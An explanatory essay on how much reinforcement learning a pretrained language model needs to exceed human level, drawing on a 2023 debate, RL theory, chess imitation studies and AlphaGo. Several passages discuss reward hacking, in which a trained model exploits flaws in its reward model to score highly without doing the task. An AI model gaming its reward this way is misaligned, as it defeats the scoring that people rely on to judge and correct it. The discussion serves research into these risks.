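# Does reinforcement learning need far more training steps to take a pretrained model past human level?

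## The claim and the terms it uses

Developers build a large language model in two main stages. In pretraining, a neural network learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of human writing, including web pages, books, scientific papers, forum threads and computer code. This produces a base model, which can continue almost any text but does not reliably answer questions. In the second stage, reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes complete answers, a person or a program scores them, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind of answer that scored well.

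Pretraining teaches a model to imitate text written by people, which might limit it to roughly human ability. Reinforcement learning has no such obvious limit, since a score can reward an answer that nobody ever wrote down. Researchers disagree about how much reinforcement learning a pretrained model needs before it outperforms the best people at a task. Some think only a very long run could do it. Others think pretraining already leaves superhuman ability in the model, and a short run brings it out. The answer affects the cost of building such systems and their safety, because a long run gives a model more opportunity to exploit flaws in the scoring.

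### The 2023 exchange

Both positions appear in a comment thread. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI safety, argued in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) that machine learning systems remain easy to fool with inputs designed for that purpose. This threatens any training scheme in which a helper system scores a main system. The helper is usually a reward model, a network that learns from human judgements and then scores outputs. Training pushes the main system to raise its score, so it will tend to learn to exploit any flaw in the reward model. Researchers call it reward hacking when a system gets a high score without doing the task. The post rates pure imitation as less risky in this respect but adds that it "maxes out at around human performance". A footnote allows for modest gains from averaging out the noise in human demonstrations, and for a little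 generalisation past the human range.

A commenter objected that a fallible reward model is only an inefficiency. When the main system finds an exploit, people rate the strange outputs poorly, developers retrain the reward model, and the process repeats. The reward model only has to be right about the kinds of outputs the current model produces. This takes extra human feedback, but the commenter expected the amount needed to keep falling, as it had so far when models grew.

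A defender of the post agreed that larger models represent more tasks, and represent them better, so reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) only has to locate a task that the network can already do. But the defender argued that the base model performs no better than the best humans in its training data, so designers who want a system that does far better than people need "RL for many more time steps". It is impractical to score a run of that length with human judgements alone, so a reward model does the scoring, and the main system hacks it. When the commenter asked whether this assumed that people would stop giving feedback during the run, the defender replied that feedback would probably continue, but too slowly and in too small a volume to get ahead of the hacking. One possible remedy the defender suggested was to return the model to an earlier state after each round of human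 feedback and repeat the training with the corrected reward model, which would make the run even longer.

In the other reply, the commenter argued that modelling the people who wrote the training data well enough probably requires a model to be smarter than they are. If so, the base model already has that ability. RLHF then only elicits a persona, meaning one of the many kinds of writer the model can write as, and this light training could be enough to reach superhuman performance.

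Neither side offered an experiment, and both hedged. *GPTs are predictors not imitators* gives a fuller defence of the commenter's reason, arguing that a language model's training task is different from the task of being a human, and harder. Suppose a textbook prints a very large number and, on the next line, its two prime factors. The author picked the primes and multiplied them, which is easy. A model that reads from left to right sees the product first, so it would have to factor the number to predict the next line. Much human writing similarly gives a result without the hours of work behind it. *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, an answer drafted in early 2025, also sees no obstacle in principle to a predictor of humans surpassing them, though it concedes that the language models of the time did not quite seem to have done so.

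Training a model on a hard task does not guarantee that it becomes good at it, though. A model can predict the rest of the textbook well without ever learning to factor the number. One objection to the argument about predictors is that human brains also work partly by minimising errors in predicting sensory input, a task that is about as hard in its unbounded form. If so, the difficulty of prediction is not enough by itself to take a model past human level.

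The commenter's reply has another gap. A faithful predictor would rarely display superhuman ability even if it had some, because the best continuation of a weak student's essay is more weak essay. If nobody in the data performs above human level, a short run has no superhuman writer to select, and training would have to build one. *How does Reinforcement Learning Affect Models* says that weak RL may look like a choice among existing personas, while strong RL moves the model towards whatever strategy earns reward, human-like or not. Its evidence is that heavy training can make a model's written reasoning harder for people to read, but a model could depart from human style in this way without exceeding anyone's ability.

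### Three claims in one argument

The defender makes three separate claims: that imitation stops at human level, that reinforcement learning can go past that level, and that doing so takes many more training steps. Evidence against one may not refute the others.

The claim that imitation stops at human level would be false if a model trained only on human examples outperformed every person who supplied them. The defender assumed that reinforcement learning can do better, writing that the model has the capacity to learn. That assumption needs its own test, because training on a reward might only change how the model uses abilities it already has. In that case, no number of training steps would be enough, and developers would need another source of new abilities. Even if imitation stops at human level and reinforcement learning goes past it, the number of extra steps needed could be small.

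Even if the claim about imitation is false, the commenter still has to show that a developer can reach superhuman ability without a long training run. Pretraining could leave that ability somewhere in the network, and reaching it could still take a long run. The defender would then be right about how much training is needed, even though the commenter was right about the base model.

### How a model learns from text and from rewards

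A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Pretraining adjusts the model's weights, its billions of internal numbers, to make the token that the human author actually wrote more probable. Formally, it lowers the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to that token. This average is lowest when the model's probabilities match those of the process that produced the text. To write something, the software draws a token according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats.

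The probability of a complete answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so a small change in the per-token probabilities can greatly change the probability of the answer. If a single bad token ruins a 500-token answer, a model that picks an acceptable token 99% of the time succeeds with probability 0.99^500, or about 0.7%. At 99.9% per token, it succeeds about 61% of the time. Real models can often recover from a bad token, so the true effect is milder. Still, the arithmetic makes the commenter's side somewhat plausible, because a slight adjustment can turn a near-certain failure into a likely success without teaching the model anything we would call new.

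In reinforcement learning, a model trains on its own attempts at tasks. Each complete attempt is called a rollout. Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a maths problem and two of them reach the right answer. Right attempts score 1 and wrong ones 0, so the average is 0.25. A common method subtracts that average from each score, which gives each right attempt a credit of +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. The algorithm then changes the network's weights slightly to make the tokens in attempts with positive credit more probable and the tokens in the others less probable. A training step is one such update, computed from a batch of rollouts on many problems. The updated model then generates the rollouts for the next step.

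If all eight attempts fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. This happens often with hard problems. When a model succeeds on one attempt in a hundred, all eight attempts fail about 92% of the time.

Developers often add a KL penalty, a cost for moving away from a reference model, usually the model as it stood when reinforcement learning began. Training then maximises

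average reward − β × KL(current model ‖ reference model),

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the current model's output probabilities have moved from the reference model's, and β sets the price of moving. The penalty discourages reward hacking. It also holds the model near its starting point, and the defender worried about this as well: a long run under such a penalty would keep a model close to its base model even where the base model was the thing that needed correcting.

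The scores can come from a reward model, as in the RLHF that the two were discussing. People compare pairs of answers, a network learns to predict which one they prefer, and that network then scores far more rollouts than anyone could read. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the scores come instead from an automatic check, such as a program that compares the model's result with the known answer to a maths problem or runs its code against unit tests.

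Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) weakens part of the defender's argument. A long run requires a reward model only if scores can come solely from human judgement, and for some tasks a program can check the answer instead. The commenter briefly mentioned heavy training on automated feedback about outcomes as a cheaper but less safe competitor to RLHF. Automatic checks can have flaws of their own, and many tasks have no such check. Still, the argument that "many more time steps" lead to a hacked reward model applies mainly to work that people have to judge, such as essays or advice. For maths and code, how long training must run is a separate question from who can pay for human raters.

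### Two baselines

"Human level in the data" means the performance of the best people whose work is in the training data. The base model's performance is usually lower than this, because pretraining teaches the model to imitate all the writers, including the weak ones. If a hundred people in the data attempted a certain kind of problem and only one could solve it, a base model that reproduced their answers in the same proportions would solve such problems 1% of the time. Reinforcement learning could then raise its success rate ninetyfold, to 90%, and the model would still be worse than the one person who gets them all right.

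Most experiments on this question compare a model after reinforcement learning with the same model before it. This can show that the training added something to the base model, but showing that the result exceeds the best people in the data requires a comparison with those people. That comparison is hard to make, partly because outsiders seldom know what a model's pretraining text contained. *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (2023) also points out that many benchmarks treat human labels as the correct answers, so a model that outdid the labellers would appear to be making mistakes.

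The same post describes five mechanisms by which an imitator could beat the people it imitates, but calls the evidence that this happens unclear. One mechanism is averaging out noise, which the FAR.AI footnote also allows for. Suppose everyone in the data has a 60% chance of answering each question of some kind correctly, and their errors are random. A model that has learned these frequencies and always gives the most probable answer will get every question right, beating everyone it learned from. Averaging fails when everyone makes the same mistake or when nobody in the data can answer the question.

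### Counting attempts

A base model that rarely solves a problem still solves it sometimes, and researchers measure this with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of *k* sampled attempts is correct. For a single problem, let *p* be the probability that one attempt succeeds. If the attempts are independent, all *k* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)^k, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^k.

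If a model has a probability *p* = 0.01 of solving a problem on each try, its pass@1 is 1%. The chance that at least one of 256 tries is correct (pass@k with *k* = 256) is 1 − 0.99^256, or about 92%.

A benchmark's pass@k is the average of these values across its problems, which can hide how a model's success is distributed among them. A model with *p* = 0.01 on every problem scores 1% at *k* = 1 and 92% at *k* = 256. A model that always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest scores 50% at both. Which model is better depends on how many attempts the user can make and whether the user can recognise the right answer among them.

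A base model's coverage is the probability it assigns to correct or high-quality complete answers. For practical purposes coverage is never exactly zero, because the network gives every token some probability. With unlimited attempts a base model would write out any proof, but so would a program that picks tokens at random. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, that program would produce a particular 1,000-token proof about once in 10^5000 attempts. Saying that an ability "was already in the model" therefore means very little without saying how many attempts it would take to see it.

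The definitions of elicitation and capability gain therefore need a budget, meaning a stated, feasible number of attempts. Elicitation means making reliable a behaviour that the base model could already produce within that budget. A capability gain means success on tasks that the base model could not do within the budget by any tested way of drawing the ability out, such as better prompts or worked examples. Whether an improvement counts as one or the other depends on the budget. If the base model solves a problem with probability *p* = 0.0001 per attempt, it has about a 2.5% chance of solving it within 256 attempts and will almost certainly solve it within 100,000. Two researchers can thus disagree about whether reinforcement learning taught the same model to solve the same problem, simply because one of them sampled more attempts.

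### What counts as many more steps

In reinforcement learning, a "time step" usually means one action in an environment, which for a language model would be one token. The exchange used the phrase loosely to mean the length of training. Researchers measure that length in training steps, rollouts, generated tokens or compute (the total arithmetic the hardware performs), and the same run can seem much longer by one measure than by another.

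In a hypothetical but plausible run, each training step uses 512 problems with 16 rollouts each, and a rollout averages 4,000 tokens. Each step therefore uses 8,192 rollouts and about 33 million tokens, and a thousand steps use about 8 million rollouts and 33 billion tokens. A team with batches a quarter of the size would need 4,000 steps to get through the same number of rollouts, so its training would seem four times as long if measured in steps. If the model's answers grow longer during training, later steps also use more compute than early ones.

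The defender claimed that training a superhuman model would take "substantially more samples" than training a human-level one, because training would have to teach the model an ability rather than locate one it already has. The defender didn't say how many more. The exchange gives a yardstick only for what counts as a large amount of RL, which is something on the order of 10% of the training steps used in pretraining. That figure came up in discussing a related worry, that a base model might be misaligned from the start. The defender thought a small amount of RL would leave that problem in place, but a large amount with an accurate reward might remove it. The 10% therefore gives an idea of how much RL the defender would consider a long run, but it isn't an estimate of how much is needed to pass human level.

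Suppose pretraining covered 10 trillion tokens in batches of 10 million. That is a million steps, and 10% of it is 100,000 steps. The thousand-step run above is 0.1% of pretraining by steps and about 0.3% by tokens. Extending that run to 100,000 steps would require scores for roughly 820 million rollouts, which helps explain why the defender did not expect people to supply them.

Even then, step counts are a poor way to compare reinforcement learning with pretraining. In this example, each pretraining step gives the network 10 million correct next tokens to learn from, while each reinforcement learning step gives it 8,192 scores, one per rollout. The hardware must also generate those rollouts before they can be scored.

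## What theory says a reward can teach

A pass/fail reward cannot teach a model to solve a problem until one of the model's attempts succeeds. Problems that the model fails on every attempt, or solves on every attempt, provide no training signal, and *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) excludes both kinds from its analysis.

### Waiting for the first success

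Suppose a base model solves a problem once in 10,000 rollouts (*p* = 0.0001). On average it needs 1/*p*, or 10,000, rollouts to produce its first success. That takes about 1,250 visits to the problem if training uses eight rollouts per visit, or about 20 visits if it uses 512.

The number of training steps depends on the batch size. Say the training set holds 51,200 problems and each step uses 512 of them, so each problem comes up once every 100 steps. With eight rollouts per visit, the first success on a given problem comes after about 125,000 steps, more than the 100,000 that counted as a large amount of RL in the earlier pretraining example. With 512 rollouts per visit, it comes after about 2,000 steps. The second run takes far fewer steps, but both generate a little over 500 million rollouts.

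Even after the first success, a model learns slowly while successes are rare. Many RLVR runs use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which applies the averaging method described earlier to a group of rollouts on the same problem. The version in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) also divides each rollout's credit by the standard deviation of the group's scores. *Actor-Curator* (2026) gives the average size of this credit as 2√(*p*(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the share of the group that succeeds. This average is largest, at 1, when half of the rollouts succeed, and drops to about 0.2 when one in a hundred does.

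In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) used a puzzle world to measure how many successes a model needs before it picks up a new behaviour. They trained small language models from scratch on nine million games, which let them control how often a model had seen a useful move. In these games a key usually opens a chest, but sometimes the lock has changed and only another tool, such as a hammer, will work. After two failures with the key, switching tools is more likely to work. They varied how often the games showed that switch, then trained the models with GRPO, giving a reward of 1 for getting out of the room in time.

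Most runs learned to switch for either all nine tested obstacles or none. The best predictor of whether a run learned to switch was the number of groups in which at least one rollout switched and won, which the team could estimate from the base model before training. A run had roughly a 10% chance of learning to switch with 10 such groups, 50% with about 35, and 90% with 80.

When the games showed the switch in 1 of 232 decisions or fewer, none of 90 runs learned it. Training made the switch rarer because the key kept earning rewards. At the 1-in-232 level, the team then tried four and eight times the budget, and 15 of 20 runs learned the switch, very close to the number predicted from the count. The extra steps helped only by supplying more successful groups. Spreading the same 1,600 problems over four times as many steps made no difference (6 of 10 runs learned the switch either way), whereas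 showing 400 problems eight times each instead of once raised the number of runs that learned the switch from 1 in 10 to all 10.

Nine of ten seeds learned the switch when the team used the whole budget for one run, but only three of ten did when the team split it into eight restarts from the base model. This counts against the defender's suggested remedy for reward hacking, in which developers return the model to an earlier state after each correction and train again.

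The figure of 35 is specific to this puzzle and training recipe. A lower learning rate, for instance, raised the requirement two- or threefold. The largest model had 85 million parameters, and nobody has checked whether such a count predicts anything for a large model trained on human text.

### Easier problems as a ladder

A longer run could help mainly by raising *p* on hard problems while the model practises easier ones. For example, a task might need 20 correct choices in a row, each between two options. A model that guesses succeeds with probability (1/2)^20, about one in a million. At eight rollouts per visit, its first success would take about 130,000 visits. If practice on shorter tasks raises accuracy to 80% per choice, the model would complete the full task about 1.2% of the time, and its first success would take about 11 visits.

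*Curriculum Design for Trajectory-Constrained Agent* (2025) analyses a decision tree of this kind. Waiting for a complete success takes exponentially more attempts as the tree gets deeper, while a curriculum can teach the correct choice one level at a time. *h1* (2025) proves a similar result for a simplified model of long tasks, in which training on gradually longer tasks needs exponentially fewer samples than training at full length from the start. *Effectiveness of Curriculum Learning Depends on Reward Sparsity and Competing Optima* (Vastola, Huang and colleagues, 2026) finds that, in a minimal learning model, a curriculum adds little when rewards are frequent, but the model may learn nothing without one when rewards are sparse.

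Developers do not always have to order the problems from easy to hard themselves. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) reports experiments in which models trained on multiplication problems with numbers of mixed lengths. The models learned the shorter problems first, and that helped them with the longer ones. When the mixture skipped some lengths, the models made no progress on the longer problems for long periods, then in some cases improved suddenly. A flat training curve is therefore weak evidence that a model has reached its limit.

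In the puzzle experiments, direct measurements also showed *p* rising on problems outside the training set. After 100 training steps with each problem repeated eight times, the chance of a winning switch on the evaluation problems had grown 2.5-fold. Without the repeats, it fell to 0.7 of its starting value.

This process can stall, however. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) finds that most of the improvement during training comes from easier examples and little from harder ones. It proposes that this happens because models keep relying on their initial internal representations, which suit the easier examples better. Models that trained on hard problems also gradually forgot easy ones, so a developer can't count on a model keeping its earlier skills as it learns harder ones. To take a model past the best people, the training problems must also eventually include ones that people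 have not solved, with a reliable way to check the answers.

### How far a KL penalty lets a model move

Even with unlimited training steps, a KL penalty can limit the result. For a pass/fail reward we can calculate that limit exactly. Let *p* be the reference model's success rate on a problem and *s* the trained model's. The cheapest way to reach *s* is to multiply the probability of every correct answer by one factor and that of every wrong answer by another. The KL divergence is then

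*s* ln(*s*/*p*) + (1 − *s*) ln((1 − *s*)/(1 − *p*)).

Training maximises *s* minus β times this amount. At the maximum, the derivative with respect to *s* is zero, which gives

ln(*s*/(1 − *s*)) − ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = 1/β.

The best possible policy therefore multiplies the odds of success by e^(1/β). *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) derives the same optimum but uses β for the inverse of the penalty weight.

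With β = 0.1, the multiplier is about 22,000. This can raise a success rate of 0.001 to 0.96, but a rate of 0.000001 only to 0.02. The table shows the best achievable success rate for several starting rates.

| Reference model's success rate | β = 0.2 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.001 | 0.13 | 0.96 | above 0.9999 |
| 0.000001 | 0.00015 | 0.02 | 0.998 |
| 0.000000001 | 0.00000015 | 0.00002 | 0.33 |

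More training steps can't get a model past these values while the reference model and β stay fixed. But some long runs periodically replace the reference model with the current one, and each replacement allows the odds to grow by the same factor again. With β = 0.1, a probability that rose from 0.000001 to 0.02 could reach 0.998 after one replacement.

Published runs often use much smaller weights than these, or no penalty. At β = 0.001 the multiplier is e^1000, so the penalty hardly restricts success on any problem a run could realistically solve. Exploration then becomes the limit. The optimal success rate may be close to 1, but the model still has to find a correct answer before training can strengthen it.

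The calculation also predicts that the ideal update never makes a problem harder, since it raises the probability of every correct answer by the same factor. Pass@k would therefore never fall at any *k*. Wu and colleagues measured such falls in trained models, so actual training must differ from the ideal update. One reason is that the ideal update treats each problem separately, while a real network uses the same weights for all of them.

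### What the base model has to supply

If exploration is the limit, the probability that pretraining gives to good answers matters a great deal. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, prove that pretraining tends to supply it, under certain conditions. They define a coverage profile,

Cov_N = Pr[π(*y*|*x*)/π̂(*y*|*x*) ≥ *N*],

where *x* is a prompt, *y* is an answer drawn from the process that generated the training data, π is that process and π̂ is the trained model. At *N* = 100, the profile is the share of answers in the data to which the model gives at most a hundredth of the probability they deserve. A low value is good.

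The coverage profile counts only how often the model falls short by a factor of *N*, whereas the ordinary pretraining loss averages over everything. The KL divergence on complete answers can grow in proportion to their length, and a few badly predicted answers can make it very large. Chen and colleagues show that the coverage profile improves with more data at a rate that need not depend on answer length. They also prove that a good profile is necessary and sufficient for Best-of-N, which samples *N* answers and keeps the one with the highest score. For training methods such as GRPO, they say only that some form of coverage is thought to be necessary.

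The main theorem assumes that some setting of the model's weights reproduces the data-generating process exactly. Linking it to a downstream task also requires the data to contain good answers to that task. If 10% of the answers in the data are correct, a coverage failure of ε in the data can become an error of up to 10ε on the task. If only one writer in a thousand gives correct answers, the error can be as large as 1,000ε. A model could therefore cover the data very well and still miss most of what the best writers can do. The theorem supports the commenter's view that pretraining leaves useful ability in the model, but it does not guarantee any ability that none of the writers had.

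Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) study the effects of poor coverage in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* They count separately how many answers an algorithm has to sample and how many it has to score. Their coverage coefficient is the largest ratio of an answer's probability under the best KL-penalised policy to its probability under the base model. If the best policy nearly always gives an answer that the base model gives once in a million attempts, the coefficient is about a million.

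They prove that, in the worst case, an algorithm must either score a large fraction of all possible answers or draw a number of samples that grows with this coefficient, up to a ceiling set by the KL penalty. The proof uses a case where one good answer is hidden among many. The algorithm can sample from the base model until it finds that answer, or search through settings of the weights, which takes time exponential in the number of adjustable dimensions. Clever exploration can greatly reduce the number of answers that need scoring, but it can't remove the need for these samples.

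The theorem applies to a simple kind of model, roughly a network in which only the last layer changes during training. That may describe light fine-tuning fairly well, but *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* finds that a similar linear approximation starts to break down under prolonged training. The theorem is therefore less reliable for the long runs that the defender had in mind.

*Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) studies a similar linear model. When the base model gives the correct answer a probability of α, the number of scored attempts needed grows roughly as 1/α, much like the waiting time above. When the base model doesn't cover the correct answer, the paper's training methods may need a number of attempts that grows exponentially with the answer's length.

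Both papers also describe a way around the problem by learning from parts of an answer. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu use a process reward model, which scores intermediate steps. Foster and colleagues show that exploring step by step can replace coverage of whole answers with coverage of individual tokens, if the model class meets an extra condition. In the 20-choice task, the complete answer has a probability of one in a million, but each correct choice has a probability of one half. Learning from each choice is much easier, provided that there is a way to identify the good choices.

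### Is there an absolute limit?

A stronger version of the argument is that reinforcement learning can never leave the base model's support, the set of answers that the model gives more than zero probability. An answer with zero probability never appears among the rollouts, so training can never reward it. This is true but rules out very little, because a network gives every finite answer some probability, as Wu and colleagues also point out. Exact zeros appear only when the sampling software discards unlikely tokens, as it does under some settings.

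Wu and colleagues therefore use a practical version of support, the set of problems that a model solves at least once in a stated number of samples. A model may still be able to solve problems outside this set. If a base model fails a problem 8,192 times in a row, the 95% upper bound on its success rate is still about 0.00037, or one in 2,700. At that rate, with eight rollouts per visit to the problem, a training run would produce its first success after about 340 visits.

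The support argument also assumes that training must discover each answer separately. In one puzzle run by Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues, the model never tried the alternative tool on a particular obstacle during training. Its probability of switching tools on that obstacle still rose by 93 percentage points, because it had learned a general habit of switching on other obstacles. Success on related problems can therefore make an answer likely before the model has produced it. How much this helps depends on how much the problems have in common, and these puzzles all had the same structure.

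### One bit per attempt

Another argument for expecting long runs is that a score contains little information. A pass/fail result carries at most one bit, which it reaches only when success and failure are equally likely. At a success rate of 1%, the average is about 0.08 bits per attempt, and at 0.01% it is about 0.0015 bits.

In pretraining, each token of text, drawn from a vocabulary of around 100,000, can carry up to about 16 bits of information, and perhaps 3 bits once the model predicts most text well. If an attempt in reinforcement learning runs to 10,000 tokens, its single bit of reward averages 0.0001 bits per token, about 30,000 times less than those 3 bits. For an attempt of a million tokens, it is about 3 million times less. The thousand-step run described earlier, with its 8 million rollouts, would supply at most 8 million bits, or about one megabyte.

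This low rate would be a serious obstacle if reinforcement learning had to build a broad new ability from nothing, but it matters much less if training only has to select something the model already has. Picking out one of a thousand kinds of writer takes about 10 bits, so the low rate is compatible with the commenter's view that light training is enough.

The figures are also upper bounds on what a model could learn, and some information is more useful than other information. Much of what a model gets from pretraining concerns details such as the exact wording of a hasty forum comment, while a score always concerns success at the task. A developer can get more information from each attempt by giving partial credit. A success that happens once in 10,000 attempts provides about 13 bits, although each of the thousands of failures around it provides almost nothing.

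The results of Foster and colleagues give another reason not to treat bits as the main constraint. In their setting, an algorithm with good exploration can learn from relatively few scores even when the base model's coverage is poor, but it cannot avoid the computation needed to find answers worth scoring. A shortage of bits may therefore limit how many subjects a model can learn more than how good it can become at one. Game-playing programs have become superhuman by learning from little more than wins and losses, but each learned a narrow task, whereas pretraining covers thousands of subjects.

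### Reliability over many steps

Small improvements compound over the steps of a long task just as they do over the tokens of an answer. Suppose a task has 50 independent steps, all of which must go right, and the model gets each one right half the time. It then completes the task about once in 10^15 attempts. If training raises the success rate to 99% per step, it completes the task about 60% of the time.

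No feasible number of complete attempts would have shown that the original model could do this, so a pass@k test would record a new ability. Yet the model already had a good chance of getting each step right. Suppose a program checks each step and lets the original model try it up to ten times. The chance of getting a given step right rises to about 99.9%, and the chance of finishing the task rises to about 95%, with no more than 500 attempts at single steps. Under the definitions used here, the improvement then counts as elicitation, because a tested method of drawing out the ability worked within the budget. Without such a checker, the same improvement might be mistaken for a capability gain.

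How much training this takes depends on whether the model is rewarded for each step or only at the end of the task. Raising the success rate on a step from 50% to 99% multiplies the odds of success by 99. A KL weight of 0.2 would allow that if each step earned its own reward. With a single reward at the end, even a weaker penalty, with a weight of 0.1, would limit the best achievable success rate on the task to about 2 in 100 billion. With no penalty at all, the first success would still take practically forever. Training on shorter tasks first avoids that wait and most of the need to reward individual steps.

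Even if reinforcement learning only turns occasional success into reliable success, its gains on long tasks may not run out soon. A model that succeeds at each step 99% of the time has an even chance of completing about 69 steps in a row, and at 99.9% about 690. Each new batch of rollouts also comes from the updated model, so attempts that were very unlikely at the start can become common enough for training to build on.

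But reliability does not help when a step requires something the model almost never produces. If one of the 50 steps needs an idea that comes up once in a million attempts, a model that is perfect on the other 49 will still complete the task only once in a million attempts.

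## Games and formal proof: how far imitation goes and how long reward training took

Players of competitive games have ratings, so researchers can compare a model with the people it learned from on the same scale. Several game-playing systems also have well-documented training runs, some starting from human play and others from random moves. This makes games the easiest place to check whether imitation stops at human level and how much reward training it takes to go further.

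### Why predicting people can be harder than being one

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, makes the fullest argument against a human ceiling on imitation in *GPTs are predictors not imitators*. He argues that predicting text can be harder than writing it, because a writer may only have to record what happened or what a computer produced, while a model has to predict it. The factoring example described earlier is one case. Another is a line on a web page that contains the output of a hash function, followed by the text that produced it. A hash function is easy to run forwards and practically impossible to run backwards, so writing the line is easy, but predicting it would mean breaking the function. Similarly, the results section of a scientific paper reports what happened in an experiment, which the scientists themselves did not know beforehand, and a news story may report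 events that nobody was clever enough to foresee.

Human mistakes are another example. A tired student may write 7 × 8 = 54 by accident, but to predict that error a model needs to know how such students go wrong. Yudkowsky compares the model to an actress who knows someone well enough to play their errors on stage without being as error-prone herself. People also spend hours or days on a text, while a network has to predict each word of it in a small, fixed number of computing steps. Yudkowsky argues that this task is harder than being a human, so it would be surprising if such a model ended up thinking the way people do.

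Several commenters accepted that human ability doesn't limit how good a model can get at prediction, but disputed this reasoning. One pointed out that human ability doesn't limit the task of being a human either, since a more intelligent person would be better at predicting events and achieving goals. Another argued that anyone comparing the difficulty of tasks has to say how well each must be done, since almost any prediction task is hard if it must be done almost perfectly. A defender of the post restated its argument more modestly, saying that text prediction keeps rewarding improvements after a model has reached human ability.

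That version is hard to dispute, but improving may barely lower the model's loss. Suppose one token in ten million belongs to a large prime factor that a model could predict only by factoring. If each such token covers three digits, guessing it adds about 10 bits of loss. Learning to factor perfectly would lower the average loss, roughly 3 bits per token, by only a millionth of a bit. Training would have many easier improvements to make first, and Yudkowsky himself says that GPT models obviously won't learn to factor large numbers. The argument removes a reason to expect a ceiling, but only experiments can show whether a model trained on human examples outperforms the people who supplied them.

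### Chess models that outplay their teachers

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) ran such an experiment in *Transcendence*. They started with about a billion human games from Lichess, a chess website, and kept only games by players below a rating cap, which was 1000, 1300 or 1500 depending on the model. The models had 50 million parameters and learned to continue the written record of a game, character by character. The records gave the moves and the result but no ratings, and the models never received the rules or a picture of the board. The team estimated each model's strength from 300 games against Stockfish, a chess engine, at three difficulty levels.

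The models capped at 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500, while the model capped at 1500 did not exceed its cap.

The improvement depended on the sampling temperature, which controls how strongly the software favours the most probable option. At temperature τ, the software usually raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1. If a model gives a good move a probability of 0.4 and two blunders 0.3 each, it blunders 60% of the time at τ = 1. It plays the good move about 90% of the time at τ = 0.1, and practically always at τ = 0.001, the setting at which the chess models reached 1500. Changing the temperature doesn't change the weights, so the model capped at 1000 gained several hundred rating points without any reinforcement learning.

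Zhang and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting, a model needs a low temperature to outscore the best expert it learned from. They assume that several experts answer the same kinds of question, that a randomly chosen expert supplies each training answer, and that the model learns the resulting mixture perfectly. Sampling from the model at τ = 1 is then like asking a random expert each time, so the model's average score equals the average of the experts' scores, which can't be higher than the best expert's. At a low temperature, the model instead gives whichever answer the experts collectively favour, as if they had voted.

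Voting can raise accuracy a lot when the experts know different things. Suppose one expert answers every algebra question correctly and guesses among four options in geometry, while another does the reverse. On a test with equal numbers of each, both score 62.5%. A model that imitates them gives the right answer a probability of 0.625 on every question, so at τ = 1 it also scores 62.5%. At a low temperature it picks the most probable answer and scores 100%. But with a hundred specialists, each knowing one of a hundred subjects and guessing on the rest, the right answer gets a probability of about 0.258 and each wrong one about 0.248. In principle the right answer still wins the vote, but only if the model has learned these probabilities very precisely.

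In chess, voting among the experts mostly removes blunders. A weak player may play sensibly for most of a game and then lose it with one blunder. If different players blunder in different ways, the sensible move still gets the most votes. Zhang and colleagues used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after each move by the model capped at 1000. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised this chance by 2.15 percentage points on average, and by more than 5 points in some positions.

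The researchers attribute the third model's failure to a lack of diversity in its data. In positions that came up often, players' moves varied less in the datasets with higher rating caps. They suggest that a 1000-rated player may resemble a 1500-rated player who makes random errors, but that a 1500-rated player doesn't resemble a 2000-rated one in the same way. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on three models, and the diversity measure excludes most of the middlegame, where nearly every position is unique. If they are right, the third model reached the limit noted earlier, which is that averaging can't remove errors most players share.

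Imitation can therefore surpass the human level in its data. However, the models that did so learned from weak players, and a rating of 1500 is far below master level. The 2023 disagreement was about the best people, whose errors are rarer and perhaps harder to outvote. Zhang and colleagues warn that removing errors is no evidence that a model could find solutions beyond any human expert. A follow-up, *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), distinguishes this removal of errors from skill selection and skill generalisation. It finds that several kinds of diversity in the data help a model surpass its sources, but those sources were simulated experts with separate areas of knowledge.

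### Go: reward training from human games and from nothing

In 2015 DeepMind's AlphaGo became the first program to beat a professional player at full-sized Go without a handicap. It was trained in the same two stages as a modern language model. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) first trained a network to predict human moves in 30 million positions, which it did correctly 57% of the time. They then trained a copy by reinforcement learning in games against earlier versions of itself, with a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss.

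The reinforcement learning took one day on 50 graphics processors, according to *Article Overview Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks*, a set of slides about the work. It consisted of 10,000 training steps of 128 games each, or 1.28 million games. At around 150 moves a game, that is some 190 million positions, about six times as many as in the human dataset.

After reward training, the network won more than 80% of its games against the network that had only imitated people. On the Elo scale, which converts win rates into rating differences, that is a lead of about 240 points, or roughly one amateur rank. The reward-trained network also won 85% of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program of the time, which played at a good amateur level. This was a substantial improvement, but on its own the network was still far weaker than the best human players. AlphaGo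 beat the professional by combining its networks with a search through possible continuations.

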